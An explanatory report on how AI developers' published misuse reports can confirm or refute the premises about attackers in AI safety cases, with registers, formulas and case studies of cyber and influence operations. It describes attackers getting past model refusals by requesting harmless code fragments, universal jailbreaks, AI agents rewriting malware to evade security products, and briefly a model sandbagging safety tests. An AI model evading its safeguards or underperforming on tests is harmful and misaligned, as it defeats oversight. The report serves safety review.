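# Using AI developers' misuse reports to check the risk premises of safety cases

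## Safety cases, their premises about misuse, and the sources that report on it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers and health services have since adopted it. More recently, the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set a research agenda on them in 2024.

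Part of any safety case concerns people who might use the system for fraud, hacking, propaganda or weapons work. A developer can test its model, but it cannot run tests on those people. It can study the ones it catches, and since 2024 the largest developers have published threat reports, which are public accounts of misuse they found on their own models or observed elsewhere. These reports are among the few sources that can show that a safety case relies on an outdated picture of attackers.

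Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. In their sketch, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event killing a thousand or more people below one in ten million per year. The scope includes the assumptions, one of which allows for a year of expected improvement in the software and prompting that people build around the model. Once actual improvement reaches that limit, the developer has to write a new safety case.

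An assumption of this sort is a premise, meaning a statement about the world that a safety case relies on and that can stop being true. The ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes assumptions as claims that people take as self-evident or true without further backing. Premises about criminals need more support than that. The remedy is an assumption register, which lists each premise in a safety case with its evidence and the date someone last checked it.

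### A premise at work

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), for example, sets out an inability argument, which concludes that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack because it is not capable enough to help with one. The argument includes the claim that the model cannot uplift a "technical non-expert" who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the power or water supply.

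The non-expert here is a threat actor, meaning a person or group that uses, or tries to use, AI to do harm. Goemans and colleagues describe someone who might be a data analyst or an engineer, knows little or nothing about cybersecurity, and has up to $1,000, several weeks, and commercially available AI models. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with an AI model than without it. Under the template, the model must not give the non-expert enough uplift to reach the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

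To check the claim, the developer gives the model hacking exercises in which it must find a string hidden in a target system, and compares the results with what an apprentice would manage. If the model falls short, the developer infers that it cannot give the non-expert an apprentice's abilities, and therefore that the non-expert cannot use it to cause harm by this route. Goemans and colleagues start with the least demanding routes because they reason that a model that fails to enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

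The exercise scores are facts about the model. They are evidence of safety only on the premise that real low-skill attackers have roughly the money, time and tools given in the definition, and that the test conditions match what those attackers can get.

The inability argument depends on the model being weak, so it no longer works once a model has dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore pairs it with a second argument for such models, in which the developer argues that its safeguards keep threat actors from using those capabilities. The second argument relies on premises about attackers at least as much as the first, because how well a safeguard works depends on who is trying to get around it and for how long.

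### How a premise fails while the model stays the same

Either argument can fail without any change to the model, because someone outside the company can publish better scaffolding, the software that directs the model. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI agents to carry out attacks largely autonomously. Ten months later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reported the same way of working in every class of actor it had investigated, and noted that free public frameworks reproduce much of the necessary scaffolding. A developer that tested its model before those frameworks spread measured what a non-expert could do with worse tools than non-experts have today.

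A premise about the attacker's budget can also fail. Anthropic found that in the spring of 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials software uses to access a model, so other people paid for it. A premise that caps the attacker's budget at $1,000 did not describe this person. It is less clear whether the campaign also counts against a premise about skill. Anthropic presents it as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious intruders, and the activist did use Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented WordPress flaw. But the activist had also built a custom scanner to find the keys, so they may not have been much of a novice.

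The number of attackers matters as well, and here the dependence is easy to write down. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, estimate the yearly harm from novices who attempt something large-scale as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. They compute R once with the safeguarded model available and once with no model at all, and the difference is the uplift. The model and its safeguards enter only through *p(t)*. Experts have to estimate *a*, *D* and *f(t)* from what they know of the world. If twice as many people start trying, the uplift doubles, and no test of the model would register it.

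Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. Their novice may have just under $30,000 to spend, about thirty times the budget of the non-expert in the cyber template. The two papers deal with different harms, so they need not agree, but the gap gives some idea of how much judgement goes into a figure that can look like a finding once it is entered in a register.

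Both groups expect developers to revise their safety cases. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to keep testing its safeguards throughout deployment, partly because a large public finds weaknesses that a small test team missed. Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that someone is monitoring the wider threat landscape, and for a written procedure for changing the safety case when that landscape changes. Feakins and colleagues, from the older engineering tradition, still think AI safety cases focus too much on the moment of release. Engineers in their field maintain the case until the system is decommissioned, and they call a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety". The term would also apply to a register whose premises about attackers all date from the launch.

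### Misuse and misbehaviour

This section concerns harm that people do with a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this "malicious use" from "malfunctions", in which the model itself causes harm. A model can act independently and still be misused. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents watched for security products that had begun to recognise the group's malware, then rewrote it until the products missed it again. The agents did this without step-by-step direction, but it is misuse because people had set the aim. By contrast, a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test, for purposes no one gave it, is misbehaving.

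Developers also disclose misbehaviour by their models outside their misuse reports, chiefly in the system cards they publish with new models and in separate accounts of incidents. A reviewer of a misuse safety case may need those documents too. Clymer and colleagues rely at one point on the claim that the model behaves in testing as it will in use, and a reviewer cannot confirm that from reports about banned hackers.

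### Where evidence about attackers comes from

Public threat reports began on 14 February 2024 with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Working with Microsoft, OpenAI had closed the accounts of five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used its models for translation, open-source research and basic coding. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed in May and covered attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Google Threat Intelligence Group traces its series to a January 2025 analysis, which it updated in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). The earliest report Anthropic lists in its series dates from March 2025.

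The first of these reports also shows how a premise can become outdated. In 2024 OpenAI judged, based on tests of GPT-4, that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations it described. The companies, models and selection of cases all differ, so the two statements do not measure a trend. They are still enough to rule out the 2024 statement as support for a premise about a current model, a problem that an undated register entry would hide.

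Developers also share unpublished information with each other, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* outlines the agreement that member firms signed in March 2025 to govern this exchange. The material can include information about possible threat actors and technical indicators. Indicators of compromise are technical traces, such as domain names or file signatures, that let others recognise an attack. They help a company block the same group again, but are much less useful to a reviewer assessing the group's skill.

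MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes two knowledge bases about adversaries. MITRE ATT&CK, public since 2015, catalogues the tactics and techniques used in cyberattacks. MITRE ATLAS, published since 2021, mainly covers attacks on AI systems and includes case studies. In October 2024, MITRE added a scheme that lets anyone submit an AI incident and shares the anonymised data with a group of trusted contributors (MITRE, 2024). The catalogues give reviewers a shared vocabulary for what attackers do, but most premises about misuse concern attacks carried out using AI systems, which are not ATLAS's main focus.

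### What the developer sees

Threat reports belong in a review because the developer has the actor's own requests to the model, often from the planning stage. Other investigators work from different evidence. A security firm that arrives after a break-in finds altered files and network traces, a social media company sees accounts and posts, and police may seize a laptop months later.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how much a developer's own records can add. On X, one of the two campaigns it describes looked like Americans complaining that data centres were raising their electricity bills. OpenAI could see in its records that the operators wrote in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in the voices of various Americans. They had also asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which set out their objectives and their plans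 for keeping accounts alive on Facebook. These records, unlike the posts, allowed OpenAI to conclude that the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company working for provincial government clients.

The requests reveal aims and methods better than results. To judge whether the campaigns had persuaded anyone, OpenAI had to look at public engagement, and it found almost none. Even with the operators' prompts, it could not establish which institution those behind the second campaign belonged to. A company's records also cover only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat actors may use different models at different stages of an operation, in which case each developer has records of only part of it. Google has a wider view than most, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations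 by Mandiant, its incident response arm, as well as on activity in its Gemini models.

### A chosen sample of an unknown total

A problem with all these sources is that they report only selected cases. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI promised in 2024 to inform the public "when warranted" and conceded that it would not stop every instance of misuse. Developers can also report only the activity they detect, and careful actors are presumably harder to detect than careless ones.

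The result is selection bias, which is error that arises because the cases seen differ systematically from the cases that exist. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws, describes the same problem in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on press coverage and submissions and so over-represents visible or newsworthy incidents.

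A biased sample can still refute a premise that something does not happen, because one well-documented case is enough. Premises about frequency are harder to check, because no one knows the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a real case of misuse is detected, investigated and published. If a developer publishes twenty cases in a year, the real total could be about forty, with half of cases published, or about two thousand, with one in a hundred published, and the report would look the same. No outside count exists to show which is closer. Even for AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail, which are well documented, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data on prevalence and severity remain limited.

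## Stating a premise so that a report could contradict it

A published case of misuse can refute a premise only if the premise specifies clearly which actors, models and actions it covers. Developers' documents contain many premises about misuse, and some are precise enough to check. In a few places, the developer also considers what would follow if a premise were false.

### Premises in developers' documents

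In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assesses whether individuals or small groups could use its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. The argument depends heavily on how long such people would need help. Anthropic expects the work to take months and a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards on almost any question in a field. A jailbreak that works only once is much less useful to someone who needs help repeatedly.

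Anthropic calls this its "core assumption" and considers the case where it is wrong, in which a non-expert might get a complete plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would reduce the risk even then, but it is less confident. It also lists changes it watches for, including in how long an attacker needs access and how many potential attackers there are. It does not specify how large a change would require revisiting the argument, so a reviewer would have to add that threshold.

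The same document puts a number on another premise, Anthropic's forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February, Anthropic knew of none in more than six months, although the jailbreaks it had found privately took longer to fix than it had hoped. Anthropic also monitors how much jailbreaks are worth, and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal one. Evidence that they are worth more elsewhere would suggest that people who find them have a reason to sell to someone else.

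A safety case also relies on the premise that its safeguards are switched on. Anthropic's filters against bioweapons work did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access without these filters. The February 2026 report came out during this period, and its redacted public version describes exemptions for a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and "a few hundred" others. A reviewer who relied on reports about banned accounts could not have noticed the gap.

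Other documents define attackers by their resources. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, has one threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. A second threshold covers teams with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. The policy lists threat intelligence among the measures for keeping track of jailbreaks. It sets no threshold for cyberattacks, and the August Risk Report also leaves them out of its core threat models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) finds that omission odd.

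In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the model's uplift "limited" for threat actors who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but is unsure how much the model might speed up people who already have the expertise. A safety case that covers both groups needs a separate premise for each.

A developer cannot test in advance for attacks that nobody has foreseen, so the cyber inability template supplements its monitoring and revision procedure with an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. In the template, Goemans and colleagues also record "defeaters", which are reasons a claim may fail despite the evidence for it: harm might arrive faster than monitoring can catch it, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a model. Their 2024 statement that no release of a language model had yet led to a novel form of cyberattack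 is also a premise.

### What the EU code asks developers to gather

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to comply with part of the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed it would apply to five to fifteen companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

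Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to monitoring their models after release. The suggested methods include:

- watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use
- analysing logs of the model's inputs and outputs in ways that preserve privacy
- collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions, and about incidents that follow from them

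Signatories have to take these examples into account but may use other methods. They also review police and media reports, research papers and incident databases to find serious incidents. If their model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, they must send the EU's AI Office a first report within two days of learning of its involvement. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

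The code also comes close to requiring an assumption register. Before release, a developer sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the remaining risk and describes the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer has to update the report if one of those conditions comes about and materially undermines the justification. A serious incident or near miss can also be grounds for an update, even if it involved only "a similar model", so an incident that Google publishes could oblige OpenAI to revisit its own reasoning.

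How much this helps depends on the wording of the conditions, and the code sets no standard for how specific they must be. Outside reviewers may not see the conditions, because the full Model Report goes to the AI Office and signatories publish summaries only "as necessary".

### Five types of premise

The kind of report that could confirm or refute a premise depends on what the premise claims.

| Type of premise | Example | What would support it | What would refute it |
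|---|---|---|---|
| Something exists | Secret biological weapons programmes are operating. | One well-documented case | Only a search thorough enough to have found any case |
| Something does not happen | No one has used AI to carry out a novel form of cyberattack. | Repeated searches that would probably have found a case | One well-documented case |
| How often it happens | Universal jailbreaks are publicly available on at most one day in five. | A count, plus an estimate of how many cases it missed | For a maximum, a count that exceeds it |
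| Which way it is moving | A growing share of threat actors use several AI models. | Two counts made in the same way at different times, showing a rise | Two such counts showing no change or a fall |
| An upper limit on what actors can do | A non-expert with AI cannot match a cybersecurity apprentice. | Realistic tests, or determined attempts that failed | One success by an actor whose starting skill is known |

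Published cases can refute a maximum even when nobody knows how many cases they miss. For example, a premise might be that universal jailbreaks are in public circulation on at most one day in five, or 73 days a year. If researchers documented them on 80 days, the premise would be false however many other days they had overlooked. If they documented three days, the premise might still be false, because they could have overlooked more than 70 others. Published cases can confirm but not refute a minimum, such as a premise that something happens at least a hundred times a year.

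Premises about trends are harder to test because a developer's ability to detect misuse can change along with the misuse itself. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that it was increasingly finding actors who appeared to use several models. More actors may have been using several models, but OpenAI's investigators may also have become better at noticing it.

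Developers usually support upper limits with tests. Anthropic, for example, concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team needs for a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR, which independently assessed the public evidence, noted that this conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. A threat report could show that someone had exceeded such a limit, but it can add little support for the limit, since a failed attempt may only mean that the person lacked skill.

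Many premises combine several types of claim and are worth splitting up. For example, "Attackers use AI for routine work and nothing more" claims both that attackers use AI for routine work and that they don't use it for anything else. OpenAI's cases amply support the first claim, but they are much weaker evidence for the second.

### Wordings that no report could contradict

Suppose a register contains the sentence "AI gives malicious actors some uplift, but the risk remains manageable." A report could hardly contradict this sentence, because it doesn't specify an actor, model or date, and nobody has decided what would count as unmanageable. If a novice used a chatbot to break into forty companies, that would be some uplift, and the developer could still call the risk manageable. A year without any known cases would also fit the sentence.

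A checkable version might be "As of December 2026, no one without professional hacking experience has used this model to break into a company's network." This claim is narrower, and some reviewers may find it uncomfortably easy to refute, but a reader of threat reports would know what to look for.

A premise can also be so narrow that later reports cannot contradict it. The premise "OpenAI found no novel capabilities in the cases it published in October 2025" will remain true whatever attackers do next, so it cannot justify a decision about a model released a year later.

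Developers can also change a premise's wording after publishing it. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models able to "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. By July it covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A report that a weapons team worked twice as fast with the model would arguably have met the February wording, but it would not meet the July one. thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that scenario. In another respect, the July threshold is broader, since it includes weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, while the February one required damage far beyond that. Developers may have good reasons for such changes. A register should keep the old wording and its date next to the new one, so that reviewers can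 tell whether the evidence changed or only the wording.

### Three premises and their register entries

The three premises below are stated so that a report could contradict them. In all three, "frontier models" means the most capable models that customers can use through a developer's own service.

| Field | Premise A | Premise B | Premise C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Threat actors use frontier models to speed up known methods of attack, and gain no offensive capability that they could not have got from public sources. | A campaign that breaks into ten or more organisations needs at least two people with professional hacking experience. | No trained biologist in a weapons programme of concern is using a frontier model for the programme's work while hiding the connection from the developer. |
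| Model and actor covered | All frontier models; anyone carrying out or preparing cyberattacks | All frontier models; criminals, activists and state-backed groups | All frontier models; people with a doctorate in biology or equivalent experience, working for a secret state programme |
| Evidence | OpenAI's conclusions from three cyber cases | Anthropic's judgement, made a year later, of what such campaigns used to require | No such user described in the novel-weapons chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report |
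| Date | October 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| Observation that would overturn it | One documented attack in which a model supplied a method or a software flaw that no public source contained | One documented campaign of that size by a single person, or by people without such experience | One user whom a developer or government links to such a programme by evidence other than the prompts |

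Premise A is that actors use models to speed up known methods and gain no new offensive capability. It follows OpenAI's October 2025 statement that it had found "no evidence of new tactics" or of novel offensive capabilities gained from its models. OpenAI reached similar conclusions in each of the three cyber cases it described. A Russian-speaking malware developer asked for pieces of code that were harmless in themselves after the model refused openly malicious requests. Korean-language operators worked on malware and phishing emails, and a Chinese-language group used ChatGPT mainly to write phishing emails and fix its tools more efficiently.

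In the first two cases, OpenAI compared what the actors got from its models with what anyone could find publicly. This is an easy standard to meet. A novice could gain an ability by getting a well-known technique to work for the first time, without contradicting premise A. A safety case about novices therefore needs a separate premise about uplift.

Premise A also claims more than its evidence supports. OpenAI had examined only its own models and could not verify what the actors did elsewhere, where the malware developer probably assembled the pieces of code. "We found no evidence" is also a weaker claim than "actors gain no new capability". The register should record these gaps, particularly now that Anthropic has published cases involving other models.

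Premise B is that an intrusion campaign against many victims, here ten organisations, needs a skilled team. Another number would work if the reviewer chose it before reading the reports. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that campaigns run by a hacktivist, separate financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator "would have required many skilled operators" a year earlier. This statement supports premise B for 2025 and counts against it for 2026.

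One expert working alone would refute the premise that the campaign needs a skilled team, but a reviewer might still want to keep a narrower version in which it needs at least one expert. The evidence of skill also has to come from something other than the attack. If investigators conclude that skilled people must have run a campaign because it was sophisticated, no campaign could contradict premise B. Better evidence includes the questions people ask the model, their mistakes, and their history before they had AI. This has become more important because *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that real attacks challenge the assumption that technical sophistication indicates how much risk an actor poses.

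Premise C is that trained biologists in programmes of concern are not covertly using frontier models. Anthropic's February report says there is credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, citing a 2025 US State Department report on compliance with arms control treaties. A reviewer could define "of concern" using the programmes described in the State Department report. The premise also has to be limited to use of the models for a programme's work, because otherwise it would be false if a weapons scientist had only asked a model to translate an email.

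The evidence for premise C is by far the weakest of the three. It is only an absence of reported cases, and there is little reason to think that a developer would have noticed such a user. A trained biologist's questions can look like ordinary research. In February 2026, Anthropic had not yet extended its filters to all the uses that work on novel weapons might involve, partly because broader filters could hold back beneficial science. It had also given less priority to reviewing conversations after the fact, which it had not found actionable enough. By July, it planned to apply its protections to a wider set of uses.

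Premise C is also hard to refute, because doing so requires identifying the user's employer. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic has since blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, but such a case counts against premise C only if investigators can connect the researcher to a weapons programme.

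## Reading a developer's case report

Premises A and B in the register rest on cases that a developer chose to publish. The developer can miss a case, drop it or keep it private at several points before publication. Knowing these points helps a reviewer judge both a single case and the total.

### How a case reaches the public

An investigation usually begins when software flags an account or someone outside the company sends a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), for example, describes one that began with a lead from WhatsApp. The investigation uncovered a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate law enforcement.

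Much misuse shows no sign that software or outsiders could detect. In October 2025 OpenAI placed a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone, where the same request, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, could come from a criminal or an ordinary user. A filter strict enough to stop every such request from criminals would also stop everyone else's, so a developer has to let some through. The developer may never open a case on actors who ask for nothing more suspicious.

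A flag then has to reach an investigator, who reads the conversations and looks for matching activity elsewhere, such as posts on social media. Investigators cannot follow up every flag, and they are presumably less likely to pursue those that look minor. At an OpenAI Forum event, two members of OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team described using AI agents, including the company's coding tool Codex, to spot suspicious patterns and take on more investigations. Such tools can raise the number of cases a company finds even if misuse has not increased.

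The investigator also has to work out which accounts belong together. OpenAI banned an account that had produced content for two Iranian operations, which analysts had previously reported as separate. OpenAI took this as a sign of a possible relationship between them, at least among the people doing the work. In another investigation, an X account had posted images that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had also shared, but OpenAI decided this was not enough to establish a connection. If an investigator misses a real link, one large group can look like three small ones, and a reviewer will underestimate its money and staff.

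Attribution, the attempt to identify who is behind the accounts, often identifies only a country. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, which is typical of mainland China but not of Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. This suggests that they were in mainland China but doesn't indicate who employed them. A premise that depends on the user's employer, such as premise C, needs other evidence.

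When a developer bans an actor's accounts, it loses sight of what the actor does next. In the same report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had eventually gone ahead without its help in planning. If OpenAI had closed the account at the refusal, it might have recorded only a failed attempt. A reviewer should therefore be careful about treating a refusal or a ban as the end of a case, especially as a banned user may return by a route that hides their identity.

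Developers often share what they found with other companies or the authorities, and sometimes learn something in return. According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), Meta confirmed an Iranian connection for an Instagram account after OpenAI shared information about the case. Such an exchange makes a published case more reliable. But if the developer only shares a case privately, outside reviewers never learn of it.

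Last, the developer decides whether to publish the case. Anthropic selects cases that are notable and new, so the tenth group to copy a known fraud is unlikely to appear in its reports, even though that group is relevant to a premise about how often the fraud happens.

### Why the count can double while misuse stays the same

A simple formula covers the points at which cases drop out:

published cases = real cases × chance detected × chance investigated × chance published

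Each chance applies only to the cases that got through the step before. With invented numbers for one developer in one year:

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 5

In this example, the developer notices 200 of 1,000 real cases, investigates 20 and publishes five. Multiplying the chances of passing each of the three steps gives an inclusion probability of 0.005, or one case in 200. The formula omits bans and private warnings because they do not remove a case from the count. Linking accounts does affect the calculation because it determines what counts as one case.

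Suppose that the developer decides to publish half of its investigations the following year instead of a quarter:

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10

The number of published cases has doubled, but the amount of misuse is the same as before. Misuse can also rise without changing the number of published cases. If real cases doubled to 2,000 but the same investigators could still handle only 20, the chance of investigation would fall to 0.05, and the developer would again publish five cases.

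The chances also differ between actors. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 cases involve careless actors, whom the developer detects 22% of the time, and 100 involve careful ones, whom it detects 2% of the time. It then detects 198 cases involving careless actors and two involving careful ones, for the same total of 200. Careful actors account for one real case in ten but, if all detected cases are equally likely to be published, only one published case in a hundred. A reader who judged attackers' skill from the published cases would underestimate it.

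The decision to publish may have the opposite effect, because a developer looking for notable cases will tend to choose the more capable of the actors it has caught. Nobody has measured either effect, so a reviewer cannot assume they cancel out.

### The three series in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make these decisions on different schedules and with different evidence.

| Series | Form | Main evidence | Period covered | Delay |
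|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separate posts on one or two operations | Activity on its own models, checked against public sources | Differs by case | From weeks to more than a year after the first known activity |
| Anthropic | Long reports at irregular intervals, with numbered threat groups | Activity on Claude | December 2025 to August 2026 in the latest report | From weeks to about nine months after Anthropic stopped the activity |
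| Google Threat Intelligence Group | A near-quarterly tracker | Gemini data, Mandiant's incident response and outside research | Mainly the time since the previous issue | Up to about four months, and longer for older incidents |

OpenAI used to compile its cases into reports. The June 2025 report has ten case studies and the February 2026 report has seven. OpenAI then published separate posts on 31 July, 25 August and 8 October 2026, the last of which covers two operations. It has also given older cases their own pages. For instance, the STORM-2035 page reprints a case from the compiled report of October 2024, so adding up the pages and reports counts some cases twice.

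The separate posts can make it easier to see what the model contributed. In February, OpenAI organised its scam cases under the actor, their behaviour, what the model produced, and the impact, while *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) has one section for AI activity and another for everything else. The campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website came from elsewhere on the internet. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts advertising the site. A reviewer can therefore see that much of the campaign would have existed without the model, which matters for any premise about uplift.

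The dates are vague. The July post says the action against the scam network happened "earlier this year", which could mean a few weeks before publication or almost seven months. The August post describes the institute's website as it was on 17 July, so OpenAI was still gathering evidence less than six weeks before publishing.

Anthropic's reports of November 2025 and September 2026 were ten months apart, so a group it stopped in December would not have appeared in a report until about nine months later. The September report describes the period it covers as "the past eight months" in the introduction and "the past six months" in the cyber chapter, while its stated dates run from December to August. This does not affect individual cases, but the number of cases per month depends on which period is used.

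The models a report covers matter as much as its dates. The cases in this report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, except for one case of illicit distillation (covertly collecting a model's outputs to train another). Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and says that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The report is therefore weak evidence about what attackers could do with Fable or Mythos if they got past those safeguards.

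Anthropic labels the actors it tracks with numbers prefixed GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". A label helps readers recognise the same actor in later reports, but it can cover any number of people. GTG-50014 covers several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. The affiliates seemed to use their own tools and workflows, but Anthropic grouped them because their methods and aims were similar.

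For each group, Anthropic tries to judge uplift in speed, scale and depth. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, which suggests speed. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, an example of scale. Depth is how far an actor gets into a target, as when an espionage group spent several days working out the design of a stolen drone vision system.

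Measuring uplift requires comparing the three hours with how long the same people took before they had Claude. ShinyHunters was stealing data before this report, and records of those earlier attacks might give a rough estimate of that time. Until someone makes the comparison, a reviewer can enter the three hours in a register as a fact about the attack, but not as a measure of uplift.

Google issued its tracker in May 2026 and again on 8 September. In the September issue, Google Threat Intelligence Group covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools, so two findings in the same issue can have reached it by different routes and rest on different evidence. If the actor used Gemini, Google may have the prompts. If Mandiant finds malware on a client's network, its investigators have the malware but may have to infer whether a model helped write it. They see it only because the victim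 noticed something and called them. A register entry based on the tracker should record which type of evidence supports the finding.

An entry also needs separate dates for the activity, the ban and the publication, where the developer gives them. If it lists only the publication date, nine-month-old evidence will look new.

### How OpenAI rates impact

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Nimmo now works on OpenAI's investigations team. The scale's six categories run from 1, the lowest impact, to 6, the highest, and describe how far an operation's content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

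| Category | How far the content has spread | Operation OpenAI placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with little sign that real people picked it up | STORM-2035's posts in 2025 |
| 2 | Several platforms, with little sign that real people picked it up | The public part of "VAGue Focus" |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some signs of reaching real audiences | The International Burke Institute campaign |
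| 4 | Beyond social media, into established news outlets | Articles by the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" |
| 5 | To politicians, celebrities or other prominent people, who respond to it or amplify it | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | To a change in policy or another concrete action, or the content includes a call for violence | None |

The low categories are easy to recognise. OpenAI reported that STORM-2035's tweets typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. In the higher categories, a single event, such as a politician's remark, can move an operation from Category 4 to Category 5.

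The scale only works for activity that investigators can see spreading. "VAGue Focus" combined public posts with covert approaches to individuals, and OpenAI had too little evidence to assess the covert part. Such an operation could therefore get a low rating and still do serious harm. The scale also does not measure whether anyone changed their mind or whether AI contributed much to the result.

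### "Dark Clark"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation that targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI called it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make the campaign's content. Much of what OpenAI knows about the operation therefore comes from employees' reports to their boss, and employees have reasons to make their work sound successful.

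OpenAI could observe some things directly. The users wrote in Russian and connected through VPNs, which hide their location. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they asked for fake leaked documents and for scripts for audio recordings, some of which later circulated online. The users also discussed staff wages at the Social Research Center and whom to hire and fire.

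OpenAI inferred from those discussions that the Russians probably controlled the centre. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that OpenAI considered whether they were only employees or observers. The inference seems sound, since an observer would have little reason to discuss pay scales. OpenAI also concluded that the centre's researchers in Latin America did not know who they were working for.

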